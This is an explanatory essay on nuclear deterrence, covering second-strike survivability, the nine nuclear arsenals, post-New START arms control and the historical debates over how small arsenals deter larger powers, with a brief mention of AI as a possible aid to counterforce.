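# Small nuclear arsenals, deterrence and the effect of advanced AI on strategic stability

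## What is a secure second strike, and who has one?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the victim could still carry it out after being attacked, so deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive in working order. A country that kept all its bombs at one airfield would deter very little, however powerful the bombs, because an enemy could destroy them all by striking the airfield first.

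Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the warheads available for use. The other seven countries have about 60 to 620 each, and several of them face an opponent with many times their warheads or wealth. They rely on the likelihood that some of their weapons would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Better sensors, more accurate missiles and now artificial intelligence have led some scholars to ask how long these countries can keep relying on that.

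### The basic terms

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used nuclear weapons. A country has a secure second strike if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, meaning harm that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Strategists disagree about how much harm is enough, but most put it far below what the two largest arsenals could inflict.

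Counterforce attacks aim at the opponent's nuclear forces, such as missile silos, submarine ports, bomber bases, warhead stores and command posts. City targeting, often called countervalue in the literature, aims at people and industry. A city is large and cannot move, so an inaccurate missile that arrives a day late will still destroy it. A warhead aimed at a silo has to land within a few hundred metres, and before the missile inside is launched. Retaliating against cities is therefore easier than a counterforce attack, and a country can prepare for it with fewer and cruder weapons.

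A disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate at all. Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from retaliation, but not to prevent retaliation entirely. A new technology could be useful for damage limitation and still fall far short of what a disarming strike requires.

Two rivals are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each has a secure second strike against the other. MAD is a condition, not a policy, and a government can be in it even while spending heavily to escape. Theorists of the "nuclear revolution" hold that MAD makes major war irrational and so should calm competition between nuclear powers.

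Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability when neither has much reason to build up its forces in peacetime. Crisis stability depends partly on the choice of weapons. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile. One side could fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each enemy silo, and perhaps destroy nearly all of the other's 1,000 warheads while keeping 80 missiles in reserve. Both governments would know this, so each would have a reason to strike first in a bad enough crisis. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would lose this advantage, because it would use all 100 missiles on 100 silos, miss some, and have none left. The United States now puts one warhead on each of its 400 silo missiles, although half of them could carry three.

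Arms-race stability weakens when measures that protect one side threaten the other's ability to retaliate. All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals. Their reasons range from ageing equipment to lobbying, but Kristensen and Korda think the most important may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as opponents improve their offensive and defensive capabilities.

### How weapons survive

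Weapons can survive an attack through hardening, concealment or redundancy, and most countries combine them.

Hardening means building something strong enough to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The usual example is the silo, a buried tube of concrete and steel with a heavy lid. Satellites can photograph silos, so their locations are known, and silos protect the missiles inside only until an attacker's missiles become accurate enough to destroy them. But an attacker still has to use warheads against them, and has to target the empty silos too if it can't tell them from the full ones. China has built about 320 silos for its DF-31B missile, and the US Defense Department judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields.

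Concealment protects missile submarines and mobile launchers. Missile submarines (SSBNs) carry nuclear ballistic missiles and are nuclear-powered, so they can stay under water for months. They are easy targets in port, so their value for retaliation depends on how many are at sea. Britain has four, of which one is in overhaul at any given time and at least one is always on patrol with about 40 warheads. After a surprise attack, British retaliation may therefore depend on a single submarine. Keeping one at sea is difficult, and patrols that lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s have reportedly stretched to between 150 and 200 days in recent years as ageing boats wait for repairs.

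A mobile launcher (a TEL in the literature) is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. In a crisis, its crew can drive it from its garrison to forests, tunnels or back roads. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea depend on these vehicles to some degree.

Bombers cannot be hidden on an open airfield for long, and few shelters would protect them from a nuclear blast, so they survive by taking off in time or scattering to other bases. Even conventional weapons threaten parked bombers. After Ukrainian drone attacks in 2025, Russia's strategic bomber fleet was down from about 67 to about 60. Unlike ballistic missiles, however, bombers can be called back after launch.

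Redundancy means having more weapons, more kinds of weapon and more channels for orders than the attacker can reliably destroy. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 mobile launchers, and each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200. On average, five would survive. This calculation overstates the defender's safety if the attempts are not independent, since a broken code or a new kind of sensor could expose every launcher at once. That risk is the argument for a "triad" of land missiles, submarines and aircraft, because a breakthrough against one would not necessarily work against the others.

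Some countries also keep the option to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, so that retaliation doesn't depend on their weapons surviving. Leaders then have only minutes to decide, and the alarm may be false. Russia and the United States rely on two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. China appears to be building a similar system. According to the US Defense Department, China's satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

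### Three ways to defeat retaliation

An attacker can try to prevent retaliation in three ways. It can destroy the weapons before launch. It can disable the nuclear command system (NC3), which consists of the sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to detect attacks and order launches. Or it can intercept the missiles in flight, as the planned US missile shield, Golden Dome, is meant to do. AI might help with any of these, by finding targets in sensor data, breaking into command networks or guiding interceptors.

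The three can work together. If a country has *N* warheads, a fraction *s* survives the first strike, the order to fire gets through with probability *c*, and defences stop a fraction *d* of what is launched, then the number that arrives is on average

*N* × *s* × *c* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a country has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, and the attacker's defences stop half of the rest. If the order to retaliate is certain to reach the launchers, five warheads arrive. The attacker would have to perform extraordinarily well to achieve this, and could still lose five cities. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the order never reaches the launchers. The average number of warheads that arrive falls to four, but the attacker actually faces a 20 per cent chance of no retaliation and an 80 per cent chance of five explosions. Command systems are tempting targets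 because a single successful attack on them might prevent the whole force from being launched.

Conventional attacks can hit nuclear forces, even when the attacker doesn't intend to. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, and Kristensen and Korda report that analysts believe some of those bases have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. But many missiles and aircraft can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, so a government under attack may not know whether its enemy is trying to win a battle or destroy its nuclear forces.

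### The nine arsenals

Only governments know the true numbers, and most publish little. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" covers warheads the armed forces could use, including those in storage, but not retired ones. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Country | Stockpile | Deployed | Main platforms | At sea or on alert in peacetime? |
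|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, 13 missile submarines, about 60 bombers | Both |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 nuclear-capable bombers | Both |
| China | 620 | about 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, 6 missile submarines, 20 bombers | Near-continuous sea patrols, possibly with warheads; most warheads in storage |
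| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines, 50 aircraft | Both; at least one submarine always at sea |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines | Both; at least one submarine always at sea |
| India | 190 | about 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, 3 missile submarines | Occasional patrols by one submarine, possibly armed; the rest in storage |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Mobile launchers, aircraft | Neither; warheads in separate storage |
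| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines | Probably neither |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles, many on mobile launchers | No operational submarine missiles; alert status unclear |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, counts between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them Russian or American. It puts the world total, including retired warheads, at about 12,200, down from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986.

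Whether a state has a secure second strike depends on its opponent as well as its number of warheads. The United States and Russia have one against any opponent. France and Britain have one as long as nobody can reliably find their submarines. China has roughly one warhead for every six American ones, which is too many to count as a small arsenal (up to a few hundred warheads) but still far from parity. For decades it kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Its silo fields, sea patrols and early-warning satellites all make a disarming strike less likely to succeed.

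It is less certain that the other four nuclear-armed states have a secure second strike. India's only operational submarine missile, the K-15, has a range of about 700 kilometres, too short to threaten China's main cities from the Indian Ocean; its longer-range successor is still in testing. Pakistan would have to bring warheads and launchers together and disperse them before an attack arrived. North Korea has tested intercontinental missiles, but there is no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for them, so its threat to Seoul or Tokyo is more believable than its threat to Chicago. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and outsiders do not know whether its submarines carry any.

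### Arms control in late 2026

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now caps strategic weapons, for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. New START had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The table's deployed figures are higher mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were at its base. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

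The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly by putting stored warheads back on existing missiles. By SIPRI's figures, the United States has about 1,300 spare warheads for its land- and submarine-based missiles, and Russia has a little over 400. Even so, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators two days before the treaty expired that Russia could get ahead by adding warheads faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. If either country deployed more warheads, it would have more weapons that it could aim at the forces of a third country with a small arsenal.

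The smaller arsenals are growing too. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add warheads and stop disclosing how many it has. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a Pentagon projection that China will reach 1,000 by 2030. In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the Iran war and to the unwillingness of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers to discuss disarmament seriously.

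On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that day that he would find it hard to make deep cuts to the American arsenal, but he also said of nuclear weapons, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth."

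## How can a small arsenal deter a much richer country?

Trump's figure of ten weapons resembles one that McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave in 1969. Bundy wrote that political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. If he was right, a poor country can deter a rich one without matching its arsenal, as long as the rich country's leaders would face a real chance of losing a few cities.

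### The attacker's expected loss

Imagine a government deciding whether to launch a first strike. Call what it hopes to gain *G*, the probability of retaliation *p*, and the harm that retaliation would do *L*. Leaving aside the other costs of war, the strike is worth launching only if

*G* > *p* × *L*.

The ratio of the two arsenals is not part of this calculation. A bomb on Washington would do the same harm whether the United States had 400 warheads left or 4,000. Wealth does not reduce *L* either, since a rich country has more to lose. But a rich country can lower *p* with better sensors, more accurate missiles and more interceptors. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) gives three physical reasons why *p* has been hard to lower. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, each one is so destructive that an attacker must find nearly all of them,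 and missiles that survive are hard to stop.

Suppose a country has 20 missiles instead of the 50 launchers in the earlier example, and each still has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike. The chance that at least one survives is then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a single intelligence breakthrough has exposed all 20 missiles, the chance that at least one survives falls to 0.8 × 88 per cent, or about 70 per cent. Doubling the arsenal to 40 missiles raises this only to 79 per cent, and no number of the same missiles can raise it above 80. Adding to the original 20 one submarine that the breakthrough would not expose, with an even chance of surviving, would raise it from 70 to 85 per cent.

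Even these figures overstate the defender's security, because an attacker that has made the breakthrough probably knows it has. That attacker faces a chance of retaliation close to zero, not 70 per cent. The defender can't tell whether the breakthrough has happened, so it has a one in five chance of facing an opponent that its missiles do not deter at all. A shared failure is therefore a greater danger to a small arsenal than a steady rise in the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon. Small arsenals are also more prone to shared failure, since a poor country may have only one type of launcher, a handful of bases and a single communications network.

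### How much harm is enough?

Strategists in the smaller nuclear powers have argued since the 1950s about how much destruction a small arsenal must threaten. Pierre-Marie Gallois, a French air force colonel, briefed Charles de Gaulle on nuclear strategy in April 1956, two years before de Gaulle returned to power. In *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960), Gallois set out the idea of proportional deterrence, in which the destruction a retaliatory force could inflict must at least cancel the benefits the aggressor expected. An aggressor had less to gain from defeating France than from defeating the United States, so France could protect itself with a smaller threat. De Gaulle adopted the idea. In 1964 he said that "a man and a country can only die but once," to explain why the two sides' megatons need not be equal.

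French strategists soon wanted a margin of safety, and by 1972 the government's defence White Paper called for the risk to an attacker to be out of proportion to the stakes, not just equal to them. Planners also intended to fire the whole arsenal at once, because a weaker country would be at a disadvantage in a long exchange. They accepted that the Soviet Union could respond by annihilating France, although some hoped that Moscow would not destroy the country it was trying to seize.

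The UK government's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) defines "unacceptable loss" much as Gallois did, but quantifying it proved harder. *Unacceptable Damage*, by the disarmament campaigner Ainslie (2013), traces the attempts through declassified files and is the source of most of the proposals in the table. The American entry is the standard for "assured destruction" set by Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968.

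| Who proposed it | Threat meant to deter the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| British inter-service study group, around 1960 | National breakdown, by one estimate needing 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads |
| British Nuclear Deterrent Study Group, 1959 | 40 cities, hit by 44 one-megaton warheads that would kill 38 million people |
| British ministers, soon afterwards | 15 cities |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, 1962 | 20 cities; or the five largest, including Moscow |
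| McNamara, late 1960s | A fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry |
| Antony Duff's official British study, 1978 | Command bunkers; four cities including Moscow; ten other cities; or 30 single targets |
| David Owen, British foreign secretary, late 1970s | One million dead |

The five-city threat became known as the Moscow criterion. The reasoning was that losing those cities would leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage to the United States, even if Britain could not destroy the country. In 1972 officials redefined the criterion as the ability to penetrate the missile defences around Moscow, reasoning that these defences showed what Soviet leaders valued most. From 1976 to 1982 Britain could guarantee the planned damage to Moscow only with two submarines at sea. When it had one, it fell back on plans to hit five or ten undefended cities.

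Britain's ability to deter Soviet leaders is unlikely to have depended on whether it had one or two submarines on patrol in a given week. Ainslie concludes that the wish for a particular weapon often shaped the choice of criterion. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official who helped make the case for Trident, similarly admitted that planners usually worked out what the existing or intended force could do and then considered whether that was enough. SIPRI notes that the number and type of targets Britain must threaten have become more ambiguous since the Cold War.

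McNamara also based his number partly on what the weapons could destroy. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Doubling the warheads to 800 would raise the industrial damage by only about one percentage point, because the second 400 would fall on much smaller towns. This gave McNamara a reason to refuse the armed forces' requests for more missiles. The calculation did not show that a Soviet leader would have accepted the loss of Moscow and Leningrad.

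Bundy thought that no such leader existed. He later used the term "existential deterrence" for the idea that nuclear war would be overwhelmingly unattractive to both sides, whatever their doctrines, as long as neither could suppose that it could disarm the other completely. The Chinese scholar Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, quotes Bundy's remark that safety from thermonuclear weapons requires "a kill rate very near 100 per cent". Bundy thought anything less was good enough only for deterrence. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear states might make the world safer. He held that once a country has enough survivable weapons to do terrible harm, extra weapons add little to its security, and a superior opponent gains little from its superiority.

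Press divides the experts into optimists and pessimists. Optimists think that a small chance of losing a couple of cities deters almost anyone. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work even in the worst circumstances, against an enemy that is enraged, desperate or already losing a war. Such an enemy may see a huge *G* in the inequality, perhaps because it expects to be attacked anyway. Many academics are optimists about other countries' arsenals, but nearly every nuclear-armed government has been pessimistic about its own, though China was the exception for decades.

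### How China relied on doubt

China tested its first bomb in October 1964. By World Bank figures, the American economy was then more than eleven times the size of China's, and the United States had nearly 30,000 warheads. China immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Jiang (2026) describes this as part of a strategic culture that treats the bomb as a political tool for deterring nuclear war and resisting blackmail, not as a battlefield weapon. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, said its purpose was to give China a "rudimentary" means of striking back.

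According to Wu, China set out to make retaliation possible but not certain. An attacker would face "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that it could not be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon. Wu therefore replaces the Cold War question "how much is enough?" with "how uncertain is enough?", and he looks for the answer in the moment when foreign governments began to believe that China could retaliate.

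China's small arsenal was not a convincing deterrent at first. In the late 1960s China had medium-range bombers that would struggle to get through air defences, and a missile, the DF-2, that needed fixed facilities and had to be launched within hours of fuelling. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said that the United States had some disarming capability against China but none against the Soviet Union. In 1974, however, American intelligence credited China with a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union, because China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres.

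China had only about 25 DF-3s at the time. Each used liquid fuel, travelled with a convoy of service trucks and took about four hours to prepare. Chinese leaders had less confidence in the missiles than foreign analysts did, because factional struggles during the Cultural Revolution had paralysed the missile industry and few missile regiments could launch anything without help from outside technicians. Wu finds that Chinese leaders became confident that they could retaliate only in the mid-1980s, about ten years after the Americans had concluded that China could. Foreign analysts couldn't see the disorder, so they assumed that the missiles China had deployed would work.

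This is good evidence that a crude force can impress foreign intelligence services, but weaker evidence that it prevented an attack. By the mid-1970s the United States was courting China as a partner against Moscow and had little reason to strike. Wu had no internal Soviet estimates and relied on a Russian colonel's 1994 article for Soviet perceptions. His claim that foreign leaders have a very low threshold is therefore inferred from what analysts wrote, not from any leader's known decision.

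China's arsenal was vulnerable to a first strike for a long time. In 2011, by the estimate Wu uses, China had about 240 warheads and the United States had nearly 5,000. China kept most of its warheads away from the missiles in peacetime, so it depended on political warning of an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu later modelled nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation far from assured in all three.

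China kept its arsenal small even when it could have afforded a larger one. By 2019 its economy was about two-thirds the size of America's, yet SIPRI estimated its stockpile at 290 warheads, compared with 3,800 for the United States. Keeping more weapons on alert would have made them more likely to survive an attack, but Chinese leaders put political control first. They have since begun to expand the arsenal rapidly, and China now relies less on an attacker's doubt about whether a first strike would succeed. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cautions that the arsenal's eventual size is unclear.

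### Risk and resolve

Deterrence also depends on whether an opponent thinks a weak country's leaders would use the weapons that survive. Retaliation after a nuclear attack is believable enough, but it is less believable that a country with 50 warheads would start a nuclear war over a border province against an opponent with thousands, because it would probably be destroyed. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, made a related point about American promises to Europe. He reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel reassured.

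The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as mobilising forces, dispersing missiles or sending troops where they may come under fire. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He described brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls, and compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery rather than the edge of a cliff. Leaders lost some of that control during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission.

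If both sides share the risk, the one that is willing to bear more of it has the advantage. Suppose the side that holds firm wins a prize worth *V* unless war breaks out, in which case it loses *L*, and that giving way is worth zero. It should hold firm as long as the chance of war is below

*V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose each side would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war. A great power that values the dispute at 5 should tolerate a risk of war of up to about 5 per cent. A small country that is fighting for its survival and values the dispute at 50 should tolerate up to 33 per cent. If the great power found a way to halve its own losses in a nuclear war, its limit would rise to 9 per cent, still far below the small country's. A poor state defending its own territory can therefore outlast a rich one that has less at stake. The advantage shifts to the opponent when the small state tries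 to take something the opponent values more.

The numbers are invented, and real leaders do not know each other's. Leaders have a reason to exaggerate their resolve, and a government that misjudges the other side may keep escalating after it should have stopped. *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D’Ambruoso, 2023) argues that vague threats are still useful because they suggest danger without trapping the leader who makes them. A leader who promises nuclear retaliation for a specific act must either carry it out or be exposed as bluffing.

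### How small powers choose differently

Small nuclear powers have different enemies and allies, and they do not all make the same threat. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who later worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, described three postures of regional nuclear powers in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014).

A state with a *catalytic* posture tries to make a patron, usually the United States, step in on its behalf, rather than threatening its enemy directly. It hints that it may reveal or use its nuclear weapons if the patron does not help. Narang classifies Israel before 1991, apartheid South Africa and Pakistan in the late 1980s as catalytic. A few bombs are enough if their purpose is to alarm Washington, and South Africa built only six.

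*Assured retaliation* means threatening to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack and little else, as China and India do. Leaders can keep the weapons under tight central control because they don't need to fire quickly. Wu would object to the word "assured" in China's case, but he and Narang agree on the purpose of its weapons.

*Asymmetric escalation* means threatening to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion. France took this approach in the Cold War, and Pakistan has since 1998. Pakistan's major cities and roads are close to its land border with India, which has a larger army. Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, to threaten advancing troops. To make this threat believable, a government may have to disperse weapons early and trust officers in the field with them, which raises the risk of accident, theft or unauthorised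 use.

Narang argues that a state with a reliable patron can choose the catalytic posture, while a state with no such patron and a stronger army next door is under pressure to adopt asymmetric escalation. A state with neither a patron nor a stronger neighbour can wait and retaliate, especially if its civilian leaders do not trust the armed forces with nuclear weapons. He found that only asymmetric escalation did much to deter conventional attacks. That result depends on a handful of countries, above all Pakistan, so it is better evidence that postures matter than of the size of their effect.

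### North Korea

North Korea and the United States are the most extreme mismatch today. South Korea's central bank estimates the North Korean economy at around $30 billion a year, roughly one-thousandth the size of the American economy. North Korea has about 60 warheads, and the United States has 3,700. North Korea still has a deterrent, so wealth and warhead numbers alone don't determine whether one country can deter another.

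D'Ambruoso points out that the United States is not behaving as though a disarming strike would work. It has not attacked North Korea, despite years of missile tests and angry threats. But it also held back in 1994, when North Korea had enough plutonium for perhaps one or two weapons and the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. Officials feared that North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul and that a second Korean War would follow. Those dangers remain, so it is hard to say how much of the present restraint is due to nuclear weapons. The weapons do at least add Japanese cities and American bases, and perhaps American cities, to the places a war would put at risk.

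A poor country's deterrent can also be dangerous because it is fragile. Narang argued in 2017 that North Korea would have reason to use nuclear weapons early in a war, before American and South Korean forces could destroy them. A 2022 North Korean law allows the country to use nuclear weapons first, and orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Such threats may make up for a lack of weapons that could survive an attack, but a false alarm could then trigger a nuclear strike just as a real attack could.

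### What small arsenals do not deter

Nuclear weapons have a poor record of preventing smaller attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably already had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Neither attack threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed state, and the attackers could reasonably expect that state not to use nuclear weapons in response.

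Some scholars think that smaller wars may become more likely when both sides have nuclear weapons. This is the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If both governments are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight below that level.

Kargil is the standard example. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought until July to remove them, and about 1,000 soldiers died by the two countries' own counts. India's arsenal did not prevent the incursion, but Pakistan's may have helped to limit India's response, since the Indian government ordered its air force not to cross the line even though this made its pilots' work harder. American pressure on Pakistan to withdraw and India's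 wish to keep foreign opinion on its side also helped to keep the war small.

In May 2025 India was less restrained. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets well inside Pakistan, including in its heartland, Punjab. The two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days before a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first did not stop India from hitting its air bases with missiles, but India did not send its army across the border, which the threat is mainly meant to prevent.

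Schelling's and Snyder's arguments lead to opposite predictions. As *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains, some scholars expect nuclear-armed rivals to be cautious about using any force at all, because any fight might escalate. Believers in the stability-instability paradox expect the clear distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons to keep nuclear threats out of most crises. South Asia gives some support to both views. India and Pakistan keep fighting, but they stop after days or weeks each time. However, each round has led the Indian government to conclude that it can safely strike somewhat deeper than before, and that conclusion could eventually be wrong.

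### Do larger arsenals win crises?

A small arsenal might deter nuclear attack but still leave its owner open to coercion. Two 2013 articles in the journal *International Organization* tested this statistically and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He divided them into 52 observations, each recording whether one country achieved its goals against one opponent. Countries with more warheads than their opponents achieved their goals more often. His explanation is a version of the brinkmanship calculation above, in which superiority strengthens a country's resolve because it expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one.

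*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001. All were compellent threats, which demand that an opponent change what it is doing or give something up, whereas deterrent threats are meant to keep an opponent from acting. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than other states to succeed with these demands, even after adjusting for the possibility that nuclear-armed states choose different disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann suggest that this is because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory and using them as punishment would do the user too much harm.

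The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and counted success in either defending something or taking it. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not, and counted only demands. Nuclear superiority could help a country hold its ground in a crisis without helping it extort concessions.

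Kroenig's sample is also small. His 52 observations come from only 20 crises and are not independent, because one country's victory is usually another's defeat, and a single crisis with several participants can enter the data many times. The United States had the larger arsenal in many of the cases, but it also had a stronger navy, a bigger economy and more allies. In a roundtable on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, Charles Glaser disputed the mechanism, arguing that the stronger side gains little from being able to kill more people in return if the weaker side can still destroy its society. In the brinkmanship example, the stronger side's *L* has hardly changed. Glaser added that in many crises between nuclear powers nobody seriously considers using nuclear weapons, so the balance of warheads is unlikely to affect the result.

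A deeper problem with both data sets is that governments choose which threats to make and which to resist. Weaker opponents may concede to an overwhelmingly superior country before any crisis begins, leaving on record only the disputes in which the weaker side is unusually determined. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that most studies have neglected this strategic selection and that both camps have drawn conclusions the evidence does not support. The same problem hides the successes of deterrence, since an attack that a government decided against leaves no crisis to count. No country has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, so there are no data on the attack that small arsenals exist to prevent.

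## Does mutual vulnerability make great powers safe, and can it be escaped?

Theorists of the nuclear revolution predicted that nuclear powers would not fight major wars against each other, and so far they haven't. The theorists also predicted that nuclear powers would stop competing for military advantage once each could destroy the other, but governments kept competing. If they did so out of habit or error, countries with secure arsenals are safer than they think. If they did so because a secure arsenal can become insecure, a country that is safe today has to keep working to stay safe, and a poor country may not be able to.

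### The theory of the nuclear revolution

The American strategist Bernard Brodie put forward the central idea in 1946. He wrote that the main purpose of the US military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis stated the theory most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), building on Brodie, Schelling and Waltz. Thirty years later, Jervis, Glaser and others reassessed the book in a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by the historian Francis Gavin.

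The theory's first premise is that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's society without first defeating its armed forces, so the loser of a war can ruin the winner. The second is that a great power can keep a secure second strike whatever its rival does. Glaser defends the second premise on the grounds that retaliating is much easier than preventing retaliation. Hydrogen bombs are cheap by a superpower's standards, and a modern society depends on only tens to a few hundred cities, industrial centres and other critical hubs. A country whose arsenal is threatened can also build more weapons or make them mobile.

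If both premises are true, neither side can win an all-out war, so the things that used to help countries win wars are worth less. Another thousand warheads, another ally or a strategic mountain pass will not change the result. The outcome of a dispute then depends on which side is willing to run more risk, and Jervis thought this usually favoured the side defending what it already had. The table compares the main predictions, as summarised by Avey (2023) in *Just Like Yesterday?*, with what happened.

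| Prediction | Reasoning | Record |
|---|---|---|
| No major war between nuclear powers | Any such war could end in mutual destruction | None so far, though India and Pakistan have fought limited conflicts |
| Few crises | Challengers learn that defenders will not give way | No superpower crisis as severe as Cuba after 1962, but repeated crises in South Asia |
| Little arms racing | Extra weapons cannot bring victory | The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads |
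| Less concern with allies, territory and the balance of power | None of them affects a country's ability to retaliate | Both superpowers kept large alliances and competed for influence around the world |
| Easy arms control | Both sides save money | Long negotiations in which each side protected its strengths |

The theory also gives great powers less reason to worry when another country acquires nuclear weapons, since the newcomer should become cautious too. But American leaders spent decades trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Joshua Rovner points out in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* (War on the Rocks).

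### Why did the competition continue?

Soviet forces approached parity with American ones in the late 1960s, and most theorists date mutual assured destruction from about then. The United States still kept improving its ability to destroy Soviet weapons. Kissinger told colleagues in 1969 that the Soviet Union's ability to hit back would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had kept both countries open to retaliation by limiting their missile defences.

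Jervis blamed mistaken ideas, especially "conventionalization", his term for thinking about nuclear war with pre-nuclear concepts. In a conventional war, it makes sense to destroy as much of the enemy's force as possible, because each tank or aircraft destroyed can do no more harm. In a nuclear war, an attacker could destroy nine-tenths of the enemy's missiles and still lose its own cities to the rest. Jervis also noticed that some officials who saw no military value in superiority wanted it anyway because they believed it impressed the Russians, and that their speeches about its importance made this more likely to be true.

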